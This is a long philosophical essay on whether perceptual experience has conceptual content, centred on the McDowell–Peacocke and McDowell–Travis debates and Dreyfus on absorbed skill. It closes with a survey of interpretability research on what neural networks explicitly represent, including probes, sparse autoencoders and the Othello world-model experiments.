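Christopher Peacocke includes these differences in the content of experience. In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, Peacocke (2001) says that a four-sided figure looks square when the viewer is struck by its symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides, and looks like a regular diamond when she is struck by its symmetry about the lines that bisect its angles. Similarly, if a pianist plays middle C together with the F-sharp above it, a listener can hear the interval as either an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth, even if she doesn't know these terms or the theory behind them.

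Peacocke holds that such ways of perceiving are not concepts but can still justify the use of concepts. He thinks that having the concept of a square partly consists in being willing to apply it when something looks a certain way. This is rational because anything that is the way it looks in such an experience is square. The perceiver need not be able to prove this, just as someone who infers P from "P and Q" need not have a theory of what "and" means. Heck also argued, in "Nonconceptual Content and the 'Space of Reasons'" (2000), that nonconceptual experience can justify belief, partly because an experience, like a belief and unlike an act of imagination, presents things as actually being so.

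McDowell objects that a rational person must be able to examine the step from her experience to her belief, and that she can't do this if her experience has nonconceptual content. Peacocke answers that she can ask herself, "Is something's looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" She uses a concept to think about the way a tile looks, but the way it looks need not be a concept, just as a stone doesn't become a concept when she thinks about it.

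Bill Brewer, who sided with McDowell, thought she would need a roundabout argument. She would have to identify what type of mental state she was in, recall that states of that type are a reason to believe that something is square, and conclude that she had such a reason. Peacocke agrees that this would be unacceptable, but on his account she reasons about the tile and needs no theory about her own mental states.

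In a 1998 reply to Peacocke, McDowell read the phrase "that way" differently. He held that when she says the tile looks that way, she is using the phrase to say how the tile looks, as she would use "square" in "it looks square", and not to refer to a way of looking. If he is right, she has a concept for the tile's exact look, and her experience can contain this concept. But Peacocke's reading also allows her to examine her reasons, so that possibility does not require McDowell's. McDowell's better argument would be that a merely nonconceptual look is like the dent in the wax. Peacocke can answer that, unlike the dent, the look is part of what her experience is like for her.

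### Paint samples

Evans had already doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Abath (2005), in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities*, describes this argument from fineness of grain as one of the usual supports for nonconceptual content. Suppose, for example, that samples 41 and 42 on a paint chart are both pale green and that a customer has no more specific concept for either.

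1. She can see that the two samples differ when they lie side by side.
2. So her experience presents them as having different shades.
3. Her concepts do not distinguish these shades.
4. So her experience has content that her concepts do not capture.

The second step is open to doubt, because the customer might notice that neighbouring samples differ without having a separate response to the exact shade of each. But both sides accept that experience presents specific shades, and McDowell attacks the third step instead. Although the customer has no word for sample 41, she can look at it and think "that shade". This thought uses a demonstrative concept, which picks something out by pointing to it, and a person can form a new one for any shade she sees. Kelly's *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* describes the appeal to such concepts as the key move in the conceptualists' case.

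McDowell also required the customer to be able to recognise the shade again after the sample has gone, if only for a short time. He worried that a concept that existed only while its sample was in view would be as empty as a gesture Wittgenstein described. Wittgenstein imagined a man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. The gesture is empty because it would fit the man's height whatever that was.

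This requirement makes his reply easy to test. If we take the chart away, wait a moment, and show the customer samples 40, 41 and 42 one at a time, she may well be unable to say which one she saw before, because people are much worse at comparing colours they see in succession than colours they see together. If so, by McDowell's own standard she never had a concept for that exact shade, although she saw it clearly. Peacocke credits the philosopher Diana Raffman with the point that people can discriminate far more than they can remember. He adds that better memories would not save McDowell's view. If a drug removed the customer's ability to recognise the shade later, she could still match the sample in front of her to another beside it, so her experience would still present a specific shade.

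McDowell could drop the requirement. Peacocke thinks it unnecessary, because the customer, unlike Wittgenstein's man, is guided by something she perceives. But Peacocke has other objections to the appeal to "that shade". The phrase contains the general concept of a shade, and it is implausible that a small child needs this concept to see the colour of a ball. Two people may also see a shape in the same way while one thinks of it as "that rectangle" and the other as "that straight-sided figure".

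These faults might be curable, since people can sometimes refer to a colour by thinking just "that". A museum visitor who looks at a vase and thinks "That is beautiful" may mean its colour and not its shape. According to Peacocke, her thought is about the colour because of the way the colour appears in her experience. The experience makes the demonstrative concept available, so the concept can't be what gives the experience its content. Heck made a similar objection, and misleading light shows its force. Under a yellow lamp, a white sample may look cream. If "that shade" refers to the sample's real colour, white, it misdescribes how the sample looks. If it refers to cream, it does so only because the sample looks cream to the viewer, and we still have to explain what it is for the sample to look that way.

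McDowell can say that the experience and the demonstrative concept arise together, so neither has to explain the other. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the attractive idea that people can single out a shade in thought because they see it.

### The look of a white wall

Peacocke had argued that demonstrative concepts are too fine-grained to match experience. "That shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are three different concepts, but he found it implausible that exactly one of them is part of the experience of a scarlet scarf. Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, finds this argument weak. Someone comparing the scarf with other red things may see its colour differently from someone comparing it with other scarlet things. An interior decorator who knows many kinds of red might also see the scarf differently from the rest of us.

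Kelly argues that demonstrative concepts are too coarse. He sees his whole office wall as the same shade of white, even though the brightly lit part looks different from the part in shadow. Psychologists call this colour constancy. If Kelly points to each part in turn and thinks "that colour", he picks out the same colour twice. No concept of a colour can capture the difference between the two looks, because the difference is not one of colour.

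His other example comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who said that the blue of a carpet would not be the same blue if it were not a woolly blue. Someone who looks at a blue carpet and a shiny blue steel ball may see them as the same colour and still sensibly wonder whether they are. She could measure the light from each, which would give her a new reason to think that they match but would not reveal how they first looked to her.

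A conceptualist could add more demonstratives, such as "that colour, on that surface, in that light". Kelly doubts that this list would ever be complete, because indefinitely many features of a situation can affect how a colour looks, and they vary between situations. But the conceptualist doesn't have to list them, because she can think "it looks like that" and mean the whole appearance of the wall, including the shadow. Kelly's examples show that concepts of colours are not enough, but they don't count against this broader demonstrative. The better objection to it is again that the wall must already look some way to her before she can refer to how it looks.

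Settegast (2023) reports in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience* that the prevalent opinion was that McDowell had lost this part of the debate. Settegast thinks the critics confuse the form of an experience with its content. On this reading of McDowell, concepts are abilities to organise what the senses supply. Someone who sees a magpie brings together patches of black and white as parts of one bird, and fills in the side she can't see. If so, it is a mistake to look for a separate concept for each sensory detail. Critics will ask why the details her concepts organise are not themselves nonconceptual content.

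Even if the argument from fineness of grain succeeds, it shows only that the customer can be in a state without having concepts for everything the state presents. Byrne could accept this and still say that the state has the same kind of content as a belief. To show that the content itself differs in kind from a belief's, Peacocke needs his further argument about ways of perceiving.

### Animals and infants

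A dog about to jump a stream sees how wide it is, and a baby sees a toy and reaches for it. McDowell thinks that people acquire conceptual capacities by learning a language, so neither the dog nor the baby has any. If perceiving required concepts, neither could perceive, and McDowell accepts that that conclusion is absurd. He calls it "a plain fact that we share perception with mere animals".

McDowell answers that we share perceptual sensitivity to our surroundings with other animals but have it in a special form. An animal's surroundings present it with problems and opportunities, such as a predator to escape or water to drink. McDowell credits animals with "proto-subjectivity", something close to a point of view, so he doesn't regard them as the unfeeling automata that Descartes apparently took them to be. But they can't step back and ask whether things are really as they appear, and so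 he denies that they experience an objective world. On this account, concepts transform the whole of human perception rather than being added to the kind of perception animals have, so there need be no nonconceptual layer that we share with them.

Peacocke calls this the hard line. It implies that a dog and a woman on the same bank can't both see the far side as a certain distance away, in the same sense of "see". He finds this hard to believe, especially because the brain structures that support vision in the higher animals resemble ours in important ways. If experience has nonconceptual content, the dog and the woman could share some of it even though only she can judge that the stream is two metres wide.

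This argument depends on the further assumption that a creature with no concepts can be in states with nonconceptual content. Bermúdez and Macpherson (1998), in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, call this the Autonomy Principle. Many philosophers who accept nonconceptual content in people reject the principle, so they can use the paint chart example against McDowell but not the dog example.

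McDowell also has to explain how children learn concepts. Peacocke considers a child whose teacher shows her a pyramid to teach her the concept. Her experience must be enough to justify applying the concept, or she couldn't learn it by looking, but the experience can't already contain the concept, or she wouldn't need the lesson. Peacocke concludes that she sees the shape nonconceptually. McDowell could say that she sees it using concepts she already has, perhaps including "shaped like that". This may work for a schoolchild, but it can't explain how an infant learns her first concepts. McDowell explains that by upbringing, which gradually turns an animal responsiveness into a capacity for reasons. He then has to allow that what an infant perceives before she has this capacity can help her acquire concepts without giving her reasons.

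Peacocke agrees with McDowell that thinking of the world as objective takes more than nonconceptual perception. An animal might be able to tell that three posts are in line only by looking at them, remembering what it saw, or noticing that they look wrong from another angle. A child who lays a straight stick along the posts to check understands that there can be other ways of finding out, and she treats their being in line as a fact that doesn't depend on how she discovers it. Similarly, someone who can think "I rolled over four times while I was asleep" knows that there are truths about her that she can't perceive or remember. But Peacocke distinguishes thinking of the world as objective from simply having states that are correct or incorrect about an objective world, which he thinks animals also have.

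McDowell cannot easily reject that distinction. He already holds that animals literally become informed about their surroundings, and if the dog misjudges the stream's width and lands in the water, it has made a mistake about the stream. It is then hard to deny that the dog's perception has some content, even though the dog has no concepts. The argument of *Mind and World* would still imply that such content could not give anyone a reason for a belief, but it would not rule out that the woman on the bank also has such content and uses it when she jumps.

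## Content in experience that has not been put into words or judgements

The woman on the bank sees many things that she never makes a judgement about, such as the pattern of ripples on the water. In *Mind and World*, McDowell treated the content of an experience as something a person could judge, for example that the stream is two metres wide. He changed this view in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), partly because of objections from the philosopher Charles Travis. He still held that human experience has conceptual content, but he withdrew his claims that this content has the form of a statement and that it includes everything the experience lets a person know directly.

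### Two people and a cardinal

Suppose two women have an equally good view of a red bird on a branch. One knows about birds and sees at once that it is a cardinal. The other has never heard of cardinals. The expert knows that the bird is a cardinal without inferring it from the bird's appearance. *A puzzle about McDowell's most recent position* (2008) quotes a passage in which McDowell contrasts such immediate recognition with comparing a bird to a photograph in a field guide.

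On McDowell's earlier view, an expert's experience of a cardinal had to contain the concept of a cardinal. A novice does not have this concept, so her experience had to have a different content. By 2008 McDowell thought that the bird might look just the same to both women. The expert can also recognise cardinals, and she applies this ability to the bird she sees. In good conditions her judgement that it is a cardinal is knowledge, although its content goes beyond the content of her experience.

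McDowell suggested that the content of visual experience might include only colours and the features that sight shares with other senses, such as shape, size, position and movement. It need not include even the concept of a bird. He gave "animal" a special role, as a description of how the experience is unified. An animal occupies space in ways that a stone does not, for example by perching or hopping.

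Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017) point out in *McDowell's New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals* that the two changes are independent. Someone could remove "cardinal" from the content of the experience and still think that the content is a statement, such as that something red is on the branch.

### Intuitional content

McDowell called the new kind of content intuitional, after Kant, who used "intuition" for the way the senses put an object before the mind. Kant held that one function of the mind unites both the parts of a judgement and the parts of an intuition. McDowell agreed but stressed that judging, unlike seeing, involves putting parts together. Someone who judges that the bird is red combines "that bird" and "red", each of which she can use in other judgements. When she looks at the red bird, she sees its colour, shape and posture as aspects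 of a single scene, and she has to "carve out" one of these aspects before she can make a judgement.

On this view, content can be conceptual before anyone has put it into words or judgements, provided that every aspect of it is already in a form the perceiver could use in a judgement. The novice may not have noticed the angle of the bird's crest and may have no word for it. But if she attends to it, she can think "its crest is tilted like that", and the content of that thought was already part of what she was seeing.

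This helps McDowell with the paint samples, because he can now agree with his critics that the customer has to see the shade before she can think "that shade". But it weakens the meaning of "conceptual", because an aspect of an experience can now be conceptual even if the perceiver has no concept for it yet. Peacocke also thinks that a person can attend to the way a tile looks and form a concept of it. McDowell would say that her concept takes on the same kind of content that her experience already had, while Peacocke would say that it refers to content of a different kind. The two accounts seem to allow her to see and judge the same things.

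### Whether this content is implicit

In everyday speech, the tilt of the bird's crest is implicit in the novice's experience until she notices it. Dennett, however, counts something as implicitly represented only if it follows logically from what a system explicitly represents. If the novice has judged that the bird is red, it follows that the bird is coloured, but nothing follows about its crest. Before she has made any judgements, the content of her experience cannot follow from them.

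Dennett's notion of tacit representation fits the expert's skill better. Her ability to tell cardinals by sight is know-how, and she may be unable to say which features she relies on. But the redness that both women see is how the bird looks to them, not know-how. A bird can look red when it isn't, whereas a faulty adding circuit gives wrong answers without anything looking any way to it.

The content might even be explicit in their visual systems. If a pattern of nerve activity has the function of carrying information about the tilt of the crest, and other processes use it, then the visual system explicitly represents the tilt by the tests of Dennett and Steiner. The novice may still not have noticed the tilt. Dennett's three terms describe how a system's machinery carries content. McDowell denies that the machinery literally has content, and his terms describe what a person has done with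 the content of her experience, so "intuitional" does not belong in the same classification as Dennett's terms.

Content in experience that has not been put into words or judgements is most like the information that Chandler calls potentially explicit because a system has yet to extract it. But getting from "∛125" to 5 requires calculation, while the novice only has to look at the crest.

### Travis's argument that the senses are silent

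Travis argued in "The Silence of the Senses" (2004) that experience has no content of any kind. On his view, sight only brings a bird into view, and the person who sees it then takes it to be one thing or another. If she is wrong, the mistake is in her judgement.

His target is content that a person could accept or reject, and that she can recognise just by having the experience. Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

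1. If experience had such content, the perceiver could recognise it from how things look.
2. In one sense, a thing looks like whatever it visually resembles. A lemon looks like a wax lemon, and also like a lemon-shaped bar of soap, so a look of this kind does not single out one content.
3. In another sense, how things look is what the evidence suggests. The same yellow object might look to be a lemon in a kitchen and soap in a chemist's shop. This does single out a content, but it depends on what the perceiver believes about her surroundings as well as on what she sees.
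4. No look is both purely visual and specific enough to single out one content.
5. So experience has no such content.

Wilson notes that the argument is compatible with representations in the brain that never become contents for the person. Travis and McDowell therefore disagree about whether experience has content for the perceiver, not about whether her visual system contains representations.

The lemon is no longer a problem for McDowell, because he can leave "lemon" out of the experience just as he leaves out "cardinal". But Travis applies the argument to shapes and colours too. An oval looks like a circle seen at an angle, and a blue thing looks like a white thing under blue light. One could reply that experience represents only that something looks lemonish. Wilson objects that this would be true of any good imitation, so experience would hardly ever be wrong and we would learn little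 about the world from it. Byrne rejects the fourth step, because he thinks that things can look a certain way without comparison to other things.

McDowell conceded in 2008 that Travis was strictly right that experience does not represent things as being so, since only content in the form of a statement could do that. He did not accept that experience therefore has no content. In a lecture in Dublin in 2013, he also rejected the first step of the argument. *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017) reports that he compared having an experience to being suddenly struck by a thought. Someone struck by a thought knows what she is thinking, and it would be absurd to ask what clue she recognised it by. McDowell held that she needs no clue to the content of her experience either.

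This is a good answer to the argument as it stands, but the comparison may not give McDowell what he needs, which is content that comes from seeing, before the perceiver has thought anything. *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* considers someone who suddenly thinks that she could inherit money by murdering her parents, and rejects the thought at once. She has still represented that thought to herself, and Travis already accepts that people do this. The Müller-Lyer lines are a more promising example, because they go on looking unequal however firmly a perceiver rejects the idea that they are. But Travis can say that they merely resemble unequal lines, and that the resemblance tempts her to a false judgement.

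### Seeing as both a relation and a content

For Travis, seeing is a relation between a person and the things in front of her. McDowell agrees, but argued in "Perceptual Experience: Both Relational and Contentful" (2013) that seeing also has content. *The middle sections of McDowell's 'Perceptual Experience'* (2014) reconstructs the argument he was opposing. On that argument, a person having an experience must be able to tell what it entitles her to believe. But an experience can seem to give her knowledge when it does not, and even a careful person can be misled. If what matters for knowledge is the experience's content, and an illusion can have the same content, it may seem that experience can't give her knowledge by bringing the thing itself into view. We would then have to give up either the claim that experience has content, as Travis does, or the claim that sight puts us in touch with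 things.

McDowell's example is an experience of something red and rectangular in front of the perceiver. He allows that an illusion could have exactly this content, but it would have it in a different way. When the perceiver really sees the thing, it is in view, and she can refer to it as "that". Her ability to see such things and her ability to tell that she is seeing them are both fallible, and McDowell thinks they are the same ability. The opposing argument assumes that she needs a second, infallible ability to check the first.

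If McDowell is right, an experience can both have content and be a relation to an object, but this does not show that the relation requires content. *The middle sections of McDowell's 'Perceptual Experience'* finds no very strong argument against Travis in McDowell's paper. McDowell still relies on his older argument that an experience without conceptual content would be a case of the Given and could not justify a belief.

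The cardinal example weakens that argument. According to Gersel and colleagues, McDowell assumed in *Mind and World* that a person can check her reasons by comparing the content of her experience with the content of her belief, to see whether the first implies the second or makes it likely. That was his reason for holding that experience must have conceptual content. The expert cannot check her belief about the cardinal this way. Her experience presents something red, crested and of a certain size, which does not imply that it is a cardinal. She could add the premise that only cardinals look like that, but then she would be making an inference, and McDowell says she isn't.

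Drawing on McDowell's reading of Sellars, Gersel and colleagues suggest that the expert's judgement that the bird is a cardinal rests on her authority as someone who can recognise cardinals by sight. They see no obvious reason why the same account should not also cover her judgement that the bird is red. If it does, McDowell needs a new reason to think that experience has conceptual content. The account also brings him close to Travis, who thinks that all perceptual knowledge comes from applying such abilities to things already in view. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) rejects both of McDowell's changes and prefers his earlier view. Returning to that view would avoid the problem, but only by giving the expert and the novice experiences with different contents.

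### Fixed or open to revision

A critic argued in 2024 that intuitional content would have to be both fixed and open to revision. It has to be fixed because it is supposed to give everyone access to the same objects, whatever else they know, and to be the final test of their beliefs. It has to be open to revision because concepts are open to revision, as McDowell accepts. Sellars held that science is rational because scientists can question any claim, though not all at once. The revision at issue would change the concepts people use to divide what they see into objects and kinds, rather than just correct a mistake about one bird seen in bad light.

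A child who learns that a dolphin is a mammal and not a fish does not start to see a different shape. This suggests that revising these concepts does not change the content of experience. But if the content stays the same whatever people learn, the critic says, it is just a fact about how human beings see, not a rule that they could have reasons to accept or reject. Treating such a fact as the final justification for beliefs would be a return to the Given.

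McDowell could reply that he said only that the bird might look the same to the expert and the novice, which does not imply that everyone in every period sees alike. Colour would be a better example against him than the dolphin, because he could leave "fish" out of the experience too. A student who learns that colours depend partly on the perceiver's eyes has revised her concept of red, but cardinals look the same to her as before. McDowell could say that she has changed her mind about what follows from a thing's being red, but still uses "red" for things that look that way. But if cardinals would look the same to her however she revised her concepts, it is unclear what her concepts contribute to how they look.

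### Absorbed skill

Someone who jumps a stream may do so without thinking about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that concepts play no part in such actions when they go well. In a 2005 address, he said that McDowell had avoided the Myth of the Given but accepted a "Myth of the Mental", the view that everything intelligible is conceptual. *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority* explains that Dreyfus wanted to allow for skills that adults share with infants and higher animals.

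At first Dreyfus took McDowell to mean that a detached mind applies general concepts to each situation. McDowell answered that the concepts can be specific to a situation, and that a mind need not be detached from what the body is doing. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, accepted the correction but still denied that concepts are at work in everything people do. A carpenter uses a concept when she notices that her hammer is too heavy for the job, but when the work goes smoothly, she doesn't notice the hammer at all. When someone leaves a room, her hand adjusts to the shape of the doorknob, though she does not see it as a doorknob, even implicitly. Dreyfus had also heard a chess grandmaster say that, when very short of time, he sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position.

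Dreyfus held that people store such skills as dispositions to respond to situations, not as representations in the mind. Dennett would probably call these skills tacit representations. The two could agree about how the skills work and disagree only about whether to call them representations.

Dreyfus also denied that a fully absorbed person is aware of herself as acting. He cited Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that when he ran for a streetcar there was no "I" in his experience. McDowell held that every action involves an "I do", even when the agent is not reflecting on it.

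Dreyfus's main evidence was that attention spoils skill. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he says that monitoring an activity reduces an expert to competence at best. His examples include Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws. McDowell explained that Knoblauch had started trying to perform the small movements of a throw as if each were a separate action, and Dreyfus found this convincing. But a player can have the idea of throwing to first base without having an idea of each turn of the wrist, so the harm done by attention does not show that the player throws without concepts. McDowell did not say that skilled people monitor themselves. Someone at the door who is asked what she is doing can say that she is leaving without working it out from her movements.

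Dreyfus replied that people exercise a capacity only on some occasions, and that it cannot "pervade" everything they do in between. McDowell's best answer is that people can use concepts passively, as when someone can't help reading a road sign. The example shows that passive use is possible, but not that it happens whenever someone opens a door.

The 2008 revision narrows the dispute, because McDowell now needs to say only that the doorknob's shape and position, as the person at the door sees them, are available for her to judge. She need not see it as a doorknob, just as the novice need not see the bird as a cardinal. Some evidence suggests that the information that guides a hand need not be available in this way. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a woman with brain damage who could not report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it. But when they asked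 her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as she reached. McDowell could say that her visual system guided her hand although she did not see the angle, while Dreyfus could say that she responded to the slot skilfully without any concept of its angle. Most people can both post the card and report the angle, so their success in posting it doesn't show whether the way they see the slot guides their hands.

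## What neural networks represent explicitly

Researchers can't easily find out which brain states guide a person's hand when she posts a card through a slot. Artificial neural networks are easier to investigate, because researchers can record every unit's activity, change any part of the network and rerun it on the same input. They can therefore test whether a network contains a vehicle for a particular content and whether the rest of the network uses that vehicle, both of which explicit representation requires.

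### Features as directions

At each stage of processing, a network's activity is a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many think that a network carries a piece of information, or feature, such as that a text is in Arabic, by moving this point in a certain direction. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each number by a weight that belongs to the direction and adding the results. If the numbers are 3 and 1 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.

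A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, and a network may need many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network uses directions that interfere with each other slightly. On a flat page, for example, three directions can be 120 degrees apart. A step of length 1 along one of them gives a reading of 1 for that direction and −0.5 for the other two, so the readings show which feature is present as long as the features seldom occur together.

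A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rebuilds each pattern of activity x from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using each with a strength a₁, a₂ and so on that is zero or more. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt pattern is from the original. The second part pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers then look at the texts that make a direction most active and guess what it stands for. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used this method to find a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held its strength high, the model's answers to unrelated questions mentioned the bridge.

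The directions that describe a network's activity well may not be the ones the network uses. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a network that records an object's colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, it needs six directions. But a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary may learn one direction for each of the nine combinations, such as "red square", which would misrepresent how the network works.

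### What a successful probe shows

Researchers who already know which property of the input they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activity. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can detect more complicated patterns.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a probe's success implies in terms of information theory. The information that activity h carries about a property Z is

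I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activity. If a sentence's subject is equally likely to be singular or plural, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that always gets the number right on new sentences shows that no uncertainty remains, so the activity carries the whole bit.

But this is information only in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. A probe may detect something that the rest of the network doesn't use. The input also carries the information, since a sentence determines whether its subject is singular. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the answer from any activity that preserved the words. Researchers prefer simple probes for much the same reason that Kirsh limited how much work a reader may do. A simple probe's success shows that the information is easy to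 extract, but it still doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Harding's three tests

Harding proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property, relative to some task, if it passes three tests:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

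A successful probe is enough for the first test, but the others require interventions. To test whether the network uses the information, an experimenter makes the activity less informative about the property, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the network gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Without information about the subject's number, it should choose each about half the time. If it instead chose "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention would have disturbed something other than the information about number.

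Harding gives an example of misrepresentation in the language model BERT. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. She can change BERT's internal activity until probes classify the word as a noun. If she is right, BERT should then give the sentence a higher score for grammaticality.

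Such experiments are hard to do cleanly. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network reads the activity, so Harding recommends training several probes and checking that the intervention changes the output of every one. The same activity also carries information about many properties, so an experimenter who removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural may disrupt information about the sentence's grammatical structure without noticing. She can't train a probe for everything that might have changed. Harding accepts that evidence for representation therefore comes in degrees.

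*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses tests much like Harding's first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Even if that is right, we need some sense in which the activity could be wrong. Otherwise, the only difference between the activity and smoke that carries information about fire is that the network uses the activity.

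### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known search for a representation inside a network used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board, and a disc can change colour many times.

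Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing told the network that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were adjacent. It learned only to continue a list of moves with a legal one. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Simply memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

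They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A nonlinear probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network, which shows how much a probe can recover before the network has learned anything. At the same layer of the trained network, it was wrong 1.7% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer.

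To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 even on boards that no legal game could produce.

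After the intervention, the network made moves that fitted the altered board and not the game it had been given. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, and it suggests that the activity can misrepresent the board. A further test would be to look for a square that the probe gets wrong when the network makes one of its rare illegal moves without intervention, and see whether correcting that square in the activity leads the network to make a legal move.

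Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. When trained instead to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for colours.

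Suppose the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or if neither is, and a linear probe can't work that out from these two facts alone. The probe starts from some number c, then adds w₁ if the first is true and w₂ if the second is. The two kinds of black disc score c and c + w₁ + w₂, and the two kinds of white disc score c + w₁ and c + w₂. Both pairs add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, so the black discs can't both score above some threshold while the white discs both score below it.

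The new description also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had to adjust the activity in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" in each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also remove a disc from the network's record of the board by adding the direction for "empty", with 0.02 errors. These results meet a demanding standard for explicit representation. The vehicle is in the network, a very simple reader can extract its content, and changing the vehicle changes the network's moves as we would expect from that content.

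### A board or a collection of local rules

An explicit record of the board could come from a general method for playing Othello or from many small rules that each cover part of the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network had more than one way of computing legal moves. From about halfway through a game, it sometimes computed the correct set of moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty. But the network still used its record of the board late in the game, since interventions at that stage left only 0.112 errors.

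In 2024, researchers supervised by Nanda examined individual units. One unit became active when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied, and it pushed the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent". This rule does not cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers correct the result when it is wrong. The researchers also found 610 units that detected, almost without error, groups of patterns that make a move to a particular square legal. Turning off one such unit in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Their best guess was that the network relies on a large collection of separate rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a more general method.

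This is compatible with the evidence that the network represents the board. Some small rules could produce the record of the board, and others could use it to pick moves. The network would then represent the position explicitly but have no vehicle that represented the rules of Othello. Fodor similarly required a chess program to represent the position but not its own rules. The network might not even have tacit knowledge of the rules in Davies's sense, because no single mechanism would be responsible for all the cases a rule covers.

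In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt. They trained models to predict Othello moves, then trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the models seemed to have recovered "enough of" the board to get the moves right.

Vafa and colleagues also gave models small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that relied on the board should give the same answer for two different lists of moves that led to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708. The trained transformer did worse than the untrained one at distinguishing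 different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

These results are compatible with the interventions, which showed that a network used the board to predict moves. A network can do that without using the board when it learns something else. Clark measured explicitness by how many uses a system can make of some information, so he would say that the board was not very explicit in these models. Kirsh's standard concerns only how easily one reader can get at the content, so by that standard the board could still be explicit in the network Li and colleagues studied.

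In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the view that networks learn the board. They tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. The models also learned very similar features, so the earlier finding was probably not peculiar to one network. But this similarity does not show that every model could use its information about the board in new ways.

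### Smith on what features leave out

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from cases like Othello. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, which he calls the weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all of their features as directions. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and this assumption were both true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe what a network does, and researchers could use it to check whether a model was safe.

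Some Anthropic researchers suggested that a model might have orders of magnitude more features than the millions they had already found. Smith thinks they believed this partly because models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. He points out that such features may not exist, because, as Dennett argued, a system can know how to do something without explicitly representing that knowledge. A network that plays chess may explicitly represent the position, but its circuits could produce correct knight moves without any feature for the rule governing them. Similarly, finding a feature for Arabic shows how a network records that a text is in Arabic, but not how it recognises Arabic.

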